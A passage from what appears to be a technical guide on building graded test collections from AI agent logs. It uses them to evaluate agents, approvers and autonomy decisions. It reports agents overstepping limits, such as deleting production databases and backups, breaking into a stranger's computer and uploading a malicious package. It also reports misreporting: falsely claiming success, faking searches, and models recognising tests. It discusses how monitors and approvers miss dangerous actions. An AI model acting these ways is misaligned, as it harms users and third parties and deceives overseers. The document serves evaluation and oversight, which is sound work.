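The case for recording less is strongest for people who never chose to use an agent. A customer who writes to the mail-order company has not agreed to have the letter copied into a log. Employees may not have chosen the agent either, and a complete log contains all their requests, mistakes and working hours. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. Staff who feel watched may move their work to a personal account that the company does not record, which would make the log less complete. Any stored record could also leak.

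Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability also discourages companies from documenting incidents, and companies can cite privacy as a more respectable reason for recording little.

One reason to log everything is that it is hard to know in advance which records will matter. Another is that the people whose privacy is at stake may need the records themselves. For example, without a log, a customer who wants to challenge the loss of their order history has only the operator's version of events.

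Much of this conflict is about how long the full text is kept and who can open it. Keeping complete logs for an initial period, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, seems the right default if few people can open them. This default is a poor fit for an agent that handles sensitive matters such as medical advice, where a leak could do lasting harm. The operator of such an agent may have to record less and accept that it will never be able to explain some incidents.

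Restricting access also makes the operator's conclusions harder to check. Ezell and colleagues warn that the regulators allowed to see confidential data may lack the expertise to analyse it. They suggest publishing part of the data or reporting trends regularly to oversight bodies, but neither would let an outsider test a particular finding. For a serious incident, it would be better to give an independent investigator the full records for a limited time, which the company has to arrange before the retention period ends.

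## Turning records into a graded collection

Suppose the mail-order company still has a year of intact logs. Most describe routine work, a few contain known incidents, and others may contain incidents that nobody noticed. Before the company can test a new agent or approval rule against these logs, it has to pick out the useful events and attach a judgement to each.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide that uses logs from a cybersecurity test as its example, begins with defining the purpose. Here, the purpose is to test agents and approval rules, and the procedure could run like this:

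| Step | What the company does about the lost table |
|---|---|
| 1. Find candidate events | Searches the logs for commands that delete or overwrite data, and gathers complaints from staff and customers |
| 2. Classify each event | Marks the deletion as an incident, not a near miss, because it did harm |
| 3. Join the records of one event | Puts the executor's record, the database's own log and the accountant's complaint under one case number |
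| 4. Mark the decision point | Chooses the moment after the usage statistics arrived and before the agent drew a conclusion from them |
| 5. Label the decision and the outcome | Notes that the agent should have asked or made a backup first, and separately notes how bad the loss was |
| 6. Remove secrets | Replaces credentials and personal data |
| 7. Fix a version | Freezes the cases, labels and grading rules under a version number |

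### Finding the events

A search for rare, serious events should aim to miss as few as possible, even if it returns more false alarms. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent deleting a database. This is rare enough that people can check every apparent case by hand and discard the false alarms.

The results of a search don't show what it missed, so somebody also has to look through the records it passed over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. (They are a different group from Wang, Alam and colleagues, who replicated reported incidents.) They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents, 2,249 from the AIAAIC repository and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database.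 They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the databases' own "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. This produced 979 records, and removing 29 duplicates left 950.

They then compared each record with the news reports it linked to and removed 255 more:

- 135 did not involve an agent as the researchers defined it. Some concerned speculative systems or marketing claims.
- 52 involved no actual failure or harm.
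- 68 involved harm that arose outside the interaction between the agent and people, for example in a dispute over training data.

That left 695 incidents. To check what the search had missed, the researchers read a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not retrieved and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that sample is representative, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the true total. All 23 fit the study's existing categories of failure, which suggests the categories cover most kinds of incident, though the count is probably too low.

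The company could copy the sampling check, but it shouldn't copy the screening, because the second criterion may discard near misses, which a test collection needs. The study also defines agents broadly. In 453 of the 695 incidents, the user was involved in everything the system did, as in a conversation with a chatbot. The system took the lead in only 242, and even those include a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

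### What public reports leave out

The Agent Incident Registry is a closer match for agents that use tools. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The registry combines several reports of one event into a single record, and it also counts a campaign with many victims as one record. Under this rule, the Hugging Face intrusion would count once, although about 700 agents took part. A company that keeps each agent's run as a separate test should still give runs from the same incident a shared case number, or one mistake could look like 700 independent ones.

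To enter the registry, an event needs at least one source that the curators have retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that establishes what happened. Of the 487 records, 457 have high confidence and 30 rest on secondary reporting. Kumar and colleagues left out another 52 leads because these had no retrievable support. They acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. A useful convention for this problem, from *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), is to describe each named incident in two clauses, one for what the public record establishes and one for what the researchers infer from it.

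Each registry record has fields for who or what acted, how the event became public, whether anyone suffered real harm, what type of system was involved, how independently it acted, what triggered the event and which safeguards existed. Curators must mark a field as unknown when the sources do not settle it. The field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records, and the sources for 390 give no information about how the safeguards performed. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the registry's public website, nevertheless describes the records as coded for what the agent could touch and whether a safeguard held. The data on reversibility and financial loss are also too patchy to analyse. These gaps come from the public sources rather than careless curation, but they are a serious problem for anyone grading decisions about permissions.

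The way an event becomes public also determines much of what the records seem to show:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researchers or vendors disclosing a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 events, 184 (38%) did real harm. If researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations with the same results, the share would have been about 24%, even though no agent would have been safer.

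A similar effect could mislead someone deciding how much autonomy to allow. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those with systems that needed approval. Kumar and colleagues rightly refuse to draw a conclusion about autonomy from these figures. Only two of the 25 records in the approval group came from real attacks or failures, and both involved harm. The other 23 were vulnerabilities and demonstrations.

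Safeguards that work are also seldom reported, and a few prolific publishers have a large influence on the figures. Of those 336 records, 24% involve real harm, but the share rises to 40% when records from the ten most common sources are removed. The authors disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells agent-security products.

The registry is more useful for suggesting tests. Kumar and colleagues intend evaluators to compare their test cases with its records, see which kinds of failure their tests lack, and write new scenarios from those records. They tried this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests. All the tests involve an attacker, and they cover three of the registry's twelve types of system. The registry's 92 failures without an attacker would supply scenarios that InjecAgent lacks. An evaluator would still have to invent most of the details, because a public record rarely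 includes the text the agent received.

A company's own transcripts have different strengths:

| | Public reports | A company's own transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Events included | Those that somebody noticed and published | Everything the recorder captured |
| Near misses | Few outside research demonstrations | Available if the log includes refused commands |
| What the agent saw | Rarely available | Available for as long as the company keeps the full text |
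| Harm to outsiders | Often the reason for the report | Easy to miss unless the victim complains |
| Products covered | Many | Usually a few |
| Who can check the selection | Anyone, at least against the published sources | Only people the company admits |

Harm to outsiders is easy to overlook in an internal collection. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The agent's log might show only a successful request. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also report that neither of the two public databases they used records how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result.

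Wei and Heim add that independent databases lack support from industry, which holds much of the missing information. Until that changes, the mail-order company would probably do best to take ideas from public reports and build its replayable cases from its own logs.

### Labelling a decision without hindsight

By the time the company builds a test from the lost table, everyone involved knows that the accountant needed the table. That knowledge can get into both the test material and the label.

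*What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) describes the first problem in tests of agents that work with a company's internal data. If evaluators copy the data after an incident ends, the copy contains the incident's timeline and root cause, so an agent that is supposed to be working at 19:05 can read the answer. The paper's solution is to rebuild the data as it stood at the chosen moment, limited to what the agent could access. For the lost table, this means leaving out every message and file created after 14:03 on 9 June, including the accountant's complaint.

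If a replay starts just before the delete command, the new agent receives the old agent's conclusion that the table "looks unused" and may accept it. To test an agent, the company should therefore start the replay before that conclusion, but to test an approver, it should start later, when there is a proposed command to approve or refuse.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) gives every model the same task, history and decision point, so differences in earlier exploration do not affect the comparison. This is fair, but an agent that would have avoided the situation, perhaps by asking at the start what "tidy up" meant, gets no credit for doing so. The paper uses 157 existing agent runs already labelled safe or unsafe, but does not treat those labels as final. That seems right, because the outcome of the original run does not settle what a new model should do partway through it.

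To keep hindsight out of the labels, the company can show labellers only the record up to the decision point. They write down which actions would be acceptable and which would not before learning what happened. For the lost table, acceptable actions might include asking the office manager, making a backup first or leaving the table alone. A label that allows only one of these would fail an agent for choosing another. Mixing in ordinary records also helps, because labellers who know that every case ended badly will look for a mistake in each.

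The outcome needs its own label, because a single score for "how bad it was" would mix the quality of the agent's decision with luck. The label should cover who was harmed, how much they lost and whether anyone could undo it. If the company had a recent backup, restoring `orders_archive` would take an hour's work. Without one, the loss might be permanent, even though the agent made the same decision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. If the agent hadn't been able to reach the backups, the same command would probably have done much less harm.

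Evaluators can also score other aspects of an incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention a set of 44 agent incidents that METR scored for overreach and deception.

### How good the labels are

Even a widely used test can have a poor answer key. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer, using a database and following a policy document. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on this test and concluded that 25 of its 50 tasks were faulty. The expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in the other eight.

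The researchers measured how often an agent would succeed at the same task in all five of five attempts. The average across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they left out the faulty tasks. Since those tasks made up half of the test, the average on them must have been about 1.6%, which is consistent with their being broken. But the search for faulty tasks was one-sided, because it started with tasks that almost every agent failed and the instructions for the AI graders excluded runs that had passed. A task that rewarded the wrong behaviour would have stayed in the test, so 40.0% may be too high.

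The logs also showed differences that were not visible in the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade. This comparison used only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is still a good reason to grade an agent's actions as well as the result.

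Careful graders can disagree about the same material. A team at Amazon had separately checked the 50 airline tasks by hand, and its verdict matched that of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kirgis and colleagues called half of the tasks faulty, so another grader who gave verdicts at random would agree with them about half the time. Correcting the two teams' 82% agreement for chance gives a κ of (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

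| Compared with the hand check by Kirgis and colleagues | Tasks called faulty | Same verdict | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 41 of 50 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 40 of 50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 36 of 50 | 0.44 |

The two models found nearly all of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but one also flagged 9 other tasks and the other flagged 12. They were good at suggesting cases for people to check but less reliable for the final verdict. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers had seen an initial set of automated results before they checked the tasks by hand. Models can also share a specific bias, as METR's investigators found when their AI analysts played down the attacking agents' conduct.

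Wang, Zhu and colleagues report better agreement between people. Two of them independently labelled 139 of the 695 incidents, and κ ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 types of failure. They had revised the definitions together over more than 16 rounds, so people who hadn't helped revise them would probably agree less. The two then divided up the other 556 incidents, so most incidents have labels from only one person.

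Having a second person check labels improves them, but it doesn't always provide a measure of agreement. In the Agent Incident Registry, the second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels. Kumar and colleagues therefore give no agreement figure, which is more honest than reporting a high one that the visible labels could have inflated.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing a rubric, which gives step-by-step instructions for deciding whether a transcript contains a particular behaviour. After refining it on some transcripts, evaluators should test it against human labels on others. If people still disagree, they may lack a fact that the record should have included, or they may differ about how much risk is acceptable. In the first case, the company can fix the record. In the second, keeping both labels and marking the case as disputed is better than forcing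 a verdict.

### Grading old runs again

Fixed rules avoid some of this disagreement. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) presents BACKDROP, a benchmark that adds everyday hazards to tasks in simulated apps. In one task, a user asks an agent to change a password to one the user has chosen, but an email from a contact, Michael, suggests a different one. The grading program checks whether the final password in the database is Michael's. If it is, the agent has followed someone with no authority to change the task.

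The program computes every verdict from stored evidence: the final state of the databases, the log of the agent's calls to the apps, and the agent's messages. The same evidence always gives the same verdict, so the researchers can regrade any of their 202,290 runs without rerunning the agent.

Storing the evidence behind each grade is valuable because the first version of a grading rule is seldom the best. One of BACKDROP's hazards is an error message that leaves it unclear whether a command, such as placing an order, took effect. The rule flags an agent that repeats the command without checking. Among flagged runs with only this hazard, the repeated command took effect a second time in 41.3%, and the app refused it in 51.2%. The stored evidence let the researchers separate these two groups, which a pass-or-fail grade alone would have combined.

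The mail-order company could do the same. Suppose its first rule fails any agent that deletes a table without asking, and the company later decides that deletion is acceptable after a tested backup. It can apply the new rule to last year's runs if it kept the commands and the final state of the database. With only the scores, it would have to run every agent again, and some of the old models may no longer be available.

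A rule can also be consistently wrong. Lia and Dipta tested their rules on 21 runs with known outcomes, and the rules classified all of them correctly. Averaging three runs for each of the seven types of failure, the test was large enough to catch programming errors but probably not errors on unusual cases. Two AI judges also read whole runs and agreed with the rules at least 95% of the time. For rare failures, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one type occurred in at most 0.5% of runs, and a judge that never reported it would have agreed at least 99.5% of the time.

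Fixed rules work best for checking what changed, such as whether a table still exists. Deciding whether the agent had good reason to make the change usually takes a person. It is reasonable to have models search for candidate incidents, have people decide what was acceptable, and turn as many of those decisions as possible into rules.

Regrading works only if the company knows which cases and rules produced each score. Each version of the collection should therefore include the redacted cases, the labels, the rubric or grading program and, for any AI grader, the exact model and its instructions. Somebody should check that redaction has not changed the test. For example, renaming `orders_archive` as `table_17` would remove the clue that it might hold old records. The company should make corrections in a new version and keep the old one for comparison. A case should keep its number even if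 its label changes. An agent's score could rise from 20.8% on one version to 40.0% on the next because the test changed, even if the agent did not improve.

### Adding ordinary runs

The collection also needs records of ordinary work. A random sample of normal activity will show how often an approver interrupts people, but most of the actions in it will be easy to judge, such as reading a file or listing the tables. An approver that blocks every delete command could still score well if the collection contains only dangerous deletions and harmless file reads.

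The company therefore also needs harmless cases that resemble the incidents. For example, an agent might delete a temporary table it created ten minutes earlier, or an old archive after the accountant has confirmed in writing that nobody needs it. AURA-Eval's 157 runs include 56 with a safe outcome, so it can test for excessive refusal as well as missed danger.

BACKDROP pairs each task that contains a hazard with a "twin" that has the same instructions but no hazard. The 16 models passed 69.5% of the twins on average, but only 31.3% of the versions with all the hazards that fitted the task. Without the twins, someone might have blamed the hazards for every failure in those versions, even though the models failed about three in ten tasks with no hazard. Even without hazards, the agents also falsely claimed success in 27.4% of the twin runs.

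The company can make similar pairs from its own incidents. For the lost table, it could keep the request and the list of forty tables, and add a note from the accountant that `orders_archive` is a duplicate and safe to delete. An agent that deletes the table only when the note is present has taken the note into account, while one that refuses in both versions is just cautious about deleting things. Because these pairs are partly invented, the company should label them that way and keep them separate from the random sample of real work.

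## Grading autonomy decisions against recorded incidents

The mail-order company can use its collection to grade three things:

- **A candidate agent.** Would a newer model delete `orders_archive`, or would it ask first?
- **An approver**, meaning a person, model or rule that decides whether an action may go ahead. Would it have let the delete command through?
- **A past decision to grant autonomy.** Was the company right to let its agent run every database command without asking anyone?

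A good result for one of these is weak evidence about the others. A reckless agent can have few recorded incidents because a strict approver blocks its risky actions, and a careless approver may go unnoticed if the agent rarely proposes anything risky.

The past decision to let the agent act on its own is the hardest to grade, because it covers every action the agent took under it. Neither one lost table nor a year without incidents would prove whether the decision was right. Graders should ask what the company knew when it made the decision, and whether it had a safer option, such as an account that could not delete tables. They also need a written record of what the company expected, so that they have a forecast to check. Suppose the company had written that at most one delete command in 1,000 would do harm, and the agent then lost one table in 200 such commands. If the true rate were one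 in 1,000, there would be an 18% chance of at least one loss in 200 commands, so the forecast may have been reasonable.

### Replaying a recorded decision

To replay the lost table with a candidate agent, the company would:

1. Load the context as it stood at the decision point and remove everything later.
2. Give the candidate the same tool definitions and permissions, with the tools disconnected.
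3. Ask for the next action and capture it without running it.
4. Compare that action with the labels.
5. Repeat this several times, because a model may choose differently on each run.

To grade an approver, the company adds the proposed command, `DROP TABLE orders_archive;`, and notes whether the approver allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

If the approver is a model, the company should run each case with and without the agent's written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation was "very credulous" towards the agents' reasoning. An approver could likewise be too quick to accept an agent's statement that "this table looks unused".

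A replay can grade only the next decision, because the log contains the database's reply only to the command the old agent sent. A new agent might count the rows in `orders_archive`, check the date of the newest order or write to the office manager. These are sensible steps, but the log has no replies to them, and the agent might still delete the table afterwards. The company should mark such a case as undecided, not as a pass. Replaying an approver has a similar limit, because the log can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. For example, the agent might have emptied the table row by row instead.

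The company has to rebuild the environment when the candidate asks for more information, when the harm happens inside a script, or when the company wants to test how an agent reacts to a refusal. For the lost table, it would restore a copy of all forty tables on an isolated machine and have a person or another model play the office manager. Connecting the candidate to the live database would be simpler, but it could cause the loss that the test is meant to predict.

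The copy should include the clutter of the original environment. In Lia and Dipta's tests, the strongest models' scores fell the most when everyday hazards were added to a clean environment. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Lia and Dipta therefore treat a score in a clean environment as an upper limit on real performance.

If the company can't restore the database, a language model can simulate the tools' replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* on about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. Another model had to pick the real continuation of a run from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated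 one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The result is impressive, but a realistic reply can still be false. If the simulator falsely reported that `orders_archive` was empty, the reply would look ordinary, but the deletion would become harmless and the test would be ruined. The researchers also used only runs for which they had the full state of the code, and many incident records are less complete.

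### How many cases are enough

Suppose the company pools its records with other shops and collects 60 dangerous actions, each from a different incident. Its approver stops 57 and lets three through, a miss rate of 5%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced this result, is about 1% to 14%. Anthropic's published test of its own approver is also imprecise because the sample is small, with nine misses in 52 cases and an interval of about 8% to 30%.

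A perfect score leaves doubt too. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of stopping all n dangerous actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent cases, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

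An approver that stops all 60 cases may still miss about one dangerous action in twenty. To support a claimed miss rate of 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

It might try to get there by taking many records from each incident, but records from one incident resemble each other. An approver that misses one agent's attack on a server will probably miss the same attack by the next agent. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results within an incident are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With n records in total and m from each incident, the collection is worth about

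n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For 300 records from 10 incidents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19. A perfect score on all 300 would then support an upper bound of about 15%, not 1%. More records from the same ten incidents would hardly help, since at this correlation the total can never exceed 20. Taking ten records from each of 30 incidents would also give 300 records, but they would be worth about 55.

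Repeated runs of the same case also form a cluster. They show how consistently an agent behaves in that situation, but they don't add new situations.

The effect is large in real collections. The Agent Incident Registry gives a 95% interval of 20% to 29% for the share of records in its main group that involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues accounted for records that came from the same website, the interval widened to 15% to 38%. By that measure, the 336 records held about as much information as 50 independent ones. The correlation is hard to estimate from a few incidents, so the company should always report the number of incidents alongside the number of records.

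### When dangerous actions are rare

The approver in the example catches 95% of dangerous actions. Suppose it also flags 2% of harmless ones. How often its flags are right depends on how common dangerous actions are:

| | Balanced collection | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 5,000 | 999,900 |
| Dangerous actions flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 100 | 19,998 |
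| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 0.5% |

The approver has the same error rates in both columns. But in ordinary work, where one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a person checking its flags would read about 210 false alarms for each real danger. Since users of Claude Code already accept 93% of permission prompts, that person would probably start approving everything. For half of its flags to be correct, the approver could flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

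Anthropic's approver does better on false alarms, stopping 0.4% of routine tool calls, and it catches about 83% of dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% of its flags would be right. The false alarms matter a great deal if each flag interrupts someone, but less if a flag only makes the agent look for another way to do the job.

The approver would also miss about five dangerous actions in every million, though the uncertainty in its catch rate means the number could be anywhere from about 1 to 14. Whether that is acceptable depends on the number of actions. If the mail-order company's agent takes 20,000 actions a year, it would attempt about two dangerous ones, and the approver would miss one about every ten years. If a provider's agents take a million actions a day, the approver would miss about five dangerous ones a day.

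The company can't estimate the rate of dangerous actions from its incident collection, because it chose those records for being dangerous. It needs a large random sample of ordinary work. If the rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous actions.

### Tests built from production transcripts

Replaying a random sample of ordinary records avoids this problem, and OpenAI has published a large test of this method. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how the model would behave after release. Once each new model was released, the same graders examined its real conversations, and the researchers compared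 the results with the forecast.

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

OpenAI also keeps a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, chosen in much the same way as the contents of an incident collection. Both methods covered 13 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in seven, about as many as guessing would. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to treat a score on past failures as a forecast of how often a new model will fail.

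The replays did less well against the simplest forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, they were closer on only 11 of the 20 misbehaviours and no better overall. OpenAI's summary compares the two only where rates changed substantially, and the replays were closer in 8 of the 11 such cases. The summary also calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. Williams and colleagues say they froze the forecasts before looking at the results but had updated their method after the model's release.

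The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the real product, and expect to reduce it. In the meantime, an error that large could easily lead an evaluator to grant autonomy that an accurate forecast would have led them to refuse.

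OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Outsiders can make the same kind of forecast with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for old data, but the result covers only chat, and Williams and colleagues say that public data would need separate testing for agents.

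*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6 in the company's replays of stored Claude Code transcripts.

These tests grade models, except for Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions, which is used to grade an approver. None uses a collection of incidents to grade a past decision to give an agent more autonomy. OpenAI says its replays have informed deployment decisions, but its summary doesn't describe one. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges that people use the model more autonomously than any earlier one, but it assesses the model as a whole, not a particular permission. Some companies may have made no formal decision to grade. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to an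 employee's, and that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions.

### Why a pass can mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone might be checking its work in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in up to 76% of transcripts from some conventional tests.

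These replays were unedited, ordinary chats, but an incident record may contain invented customers, simulated replies and a table tempting enough to arouse suspicion. The company can check whether its edits give the test away by mixing edited records with untouched ones and asking a separate model which are tests. If the model labels the edited records as tests more often than the untouched ones, the editing has probably left clues. The check can't show whether the candidate would act on those clues.

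A model may also pass because its training data included the incident, so the company should score published and private cases separately. Suppose 20 of its 60 cases were public before the approver's model finished training, and all three misses are among the other 40. The miss rate on the private cases is then 7.5%, with an interval of about 2% to 20%, so the 5% figure probably understates the miss rate on new incidents.

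Cases also go out of date. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview on an Anthropic test of destructive actions on production systems. Such a test may soon no longer distinguish careful models from careless ones. A low failure rate on it also doesn't show that other kinds of failure are equally rare. Mythos 5, from the same line of models, later uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry during a security test.

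The company should keep the cases that every current model passes, since a later model could fail them, but report them separately.

### Finding out why an agent did it

A replay shows that an agent deletes the table in one situation. To predict what it will do in others, the company needs to know why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models, cautions that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model has bad aims. It adds that researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations.

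*Model Incrimination* describes a method in which investigators read the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. For the lost table, they might extend the usage statistic from ninety days to a full year, so that it shows the accountant's yearly query. A second version might replace "tidy up" with "list any problems in", and a third might add a warning that deletion is permanent. If only the longer statistic stops the agent, it probably misread the evidence. If it deletes the table in every version, the company has a more serious problem that a clearer instruction won't solve. The researchers can't check their conclusions against a known record of the model's motives, so they look for several experiments that support the same explanation.

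Asking the model is less reliable. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's computer during a security exercise. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it took the computer for a purpose-built target in 79% of its answers and for a real machine within the exercise in the other 21%, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It never gave the correct answer. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic relied more on re-running the transcripts and examining the model's internal activity for its September assessment.

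METR wants outside researchers to do this kind of work after serious incidents. METR set out its proposal on 28 July 2026 in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. (A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations.) The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the two sets of questions it wants answered:

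- **What the agent did and might have done.** This includes how its reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances.
- **Where the behaviour came from.** Investigators would look for training runs that rewarded it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

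For an autonomy decision, the most valuable question is probably what the agent would have done in other circumstances, because no log can record that. Searching the training data could also show whether an incident was a freak event or something the model had practised.

Developers have accepted parts of this. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement was useful before METR had reported anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling material for METR, the company found the transcripts its first search had missed, which led it to the Opus 4.6 incident.

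OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would assess its models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October, and that OpenAI can choose which staff another assessor, Apollo Research, may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) A clean report produced under such limits is a weaker reason to grant autonomy, even if its findings are correct.

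### A rule for refusing and granting autonomy

Before it tests anything, the company should write down which kind of action it is considering, the highest miss rate it will accept, and who approves such actions now. It can then apply this rule to the independent cases:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above the limit | Refuse |
| The interval includes the limit | Keep the present approvals and collect more cases |
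| The whole interval is below the limit | Allow a limited trial, if a random sample of ordinary work supports it |

Suppose the limit is 0.1%. The approver that missed 3 of 60 cases has a miss-rate interval of about 1% to 14%, so the company refuses autonomy. If the approver had missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, and the company would keep its present approvals. Granting autonomy at this limit would take about 3,000 cases with no misses.

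A single miss in 60 cases would not be enough to refuse an approver, because one exactly at the limit would have a 6% chance of at least one miss. Someone should still read the missed case closely. Refusing approvers after any miss would become unreasonable as the collection grew. With 3,000 cases, it would exclude 95% of approvers whose true miss rate was 0.1%.

A trial should begin with actions that people can undo. The company should forecast the number of failures beforehand and compare the forecast with the result, as Williams and colleagues did. This would also let somebody grade the decision later. The company should repeat the tests whenever the model, tools or permissions change. METR (2026) similarly considers regular assessments of a company more promising than a single check when a model comes out.

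Much of the case for making refusal easier than approval is that a confirmed failure proves the approver can fail, while a pass covers only the situations in the collection. A company can also reverse a wrong refusal the next month, but it may permanently lose a database table if it wrongly grants autonomy. Contamination and outdated cases both make a candidate look safer than it is.

But other errors make a candidate look worse. A faulty label or a badly simulated tool can cause a good decision to be graded as a failure. Even recognizing the test can make a candidate look worse. In Anthropic's simulated incident, the two later models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. So before the company refuses the candidate because of a few failures, it should have a second person check them.

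The limit can also be too strict. If the mail-order company's agent attempts two dangerous actions a year and the company has tested backups, a 5% miss rate may be acceptable. At a limit of 20%, the same 3 misses in 60 would justify a trial. The rule tends to lead to refusal only when the limit is low compared with what the collection can measure. The limit should be that low for actions that nobody can undo.

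The strongest objection is that refusing autonomy doesn't make the present arrangement safe. If the office manager approves almost every request without reading it, those approvals protect very little. The company should therefore test the office manager on the same 60 cases, mixed with enough harmless ones to resemble a normal day. If the office manager misses ten and the model misses three, the model is probably the better approver, even though it fails the 0.1% limit. The company could then let the model screen every request and send the office manager only the irreversible deletions.

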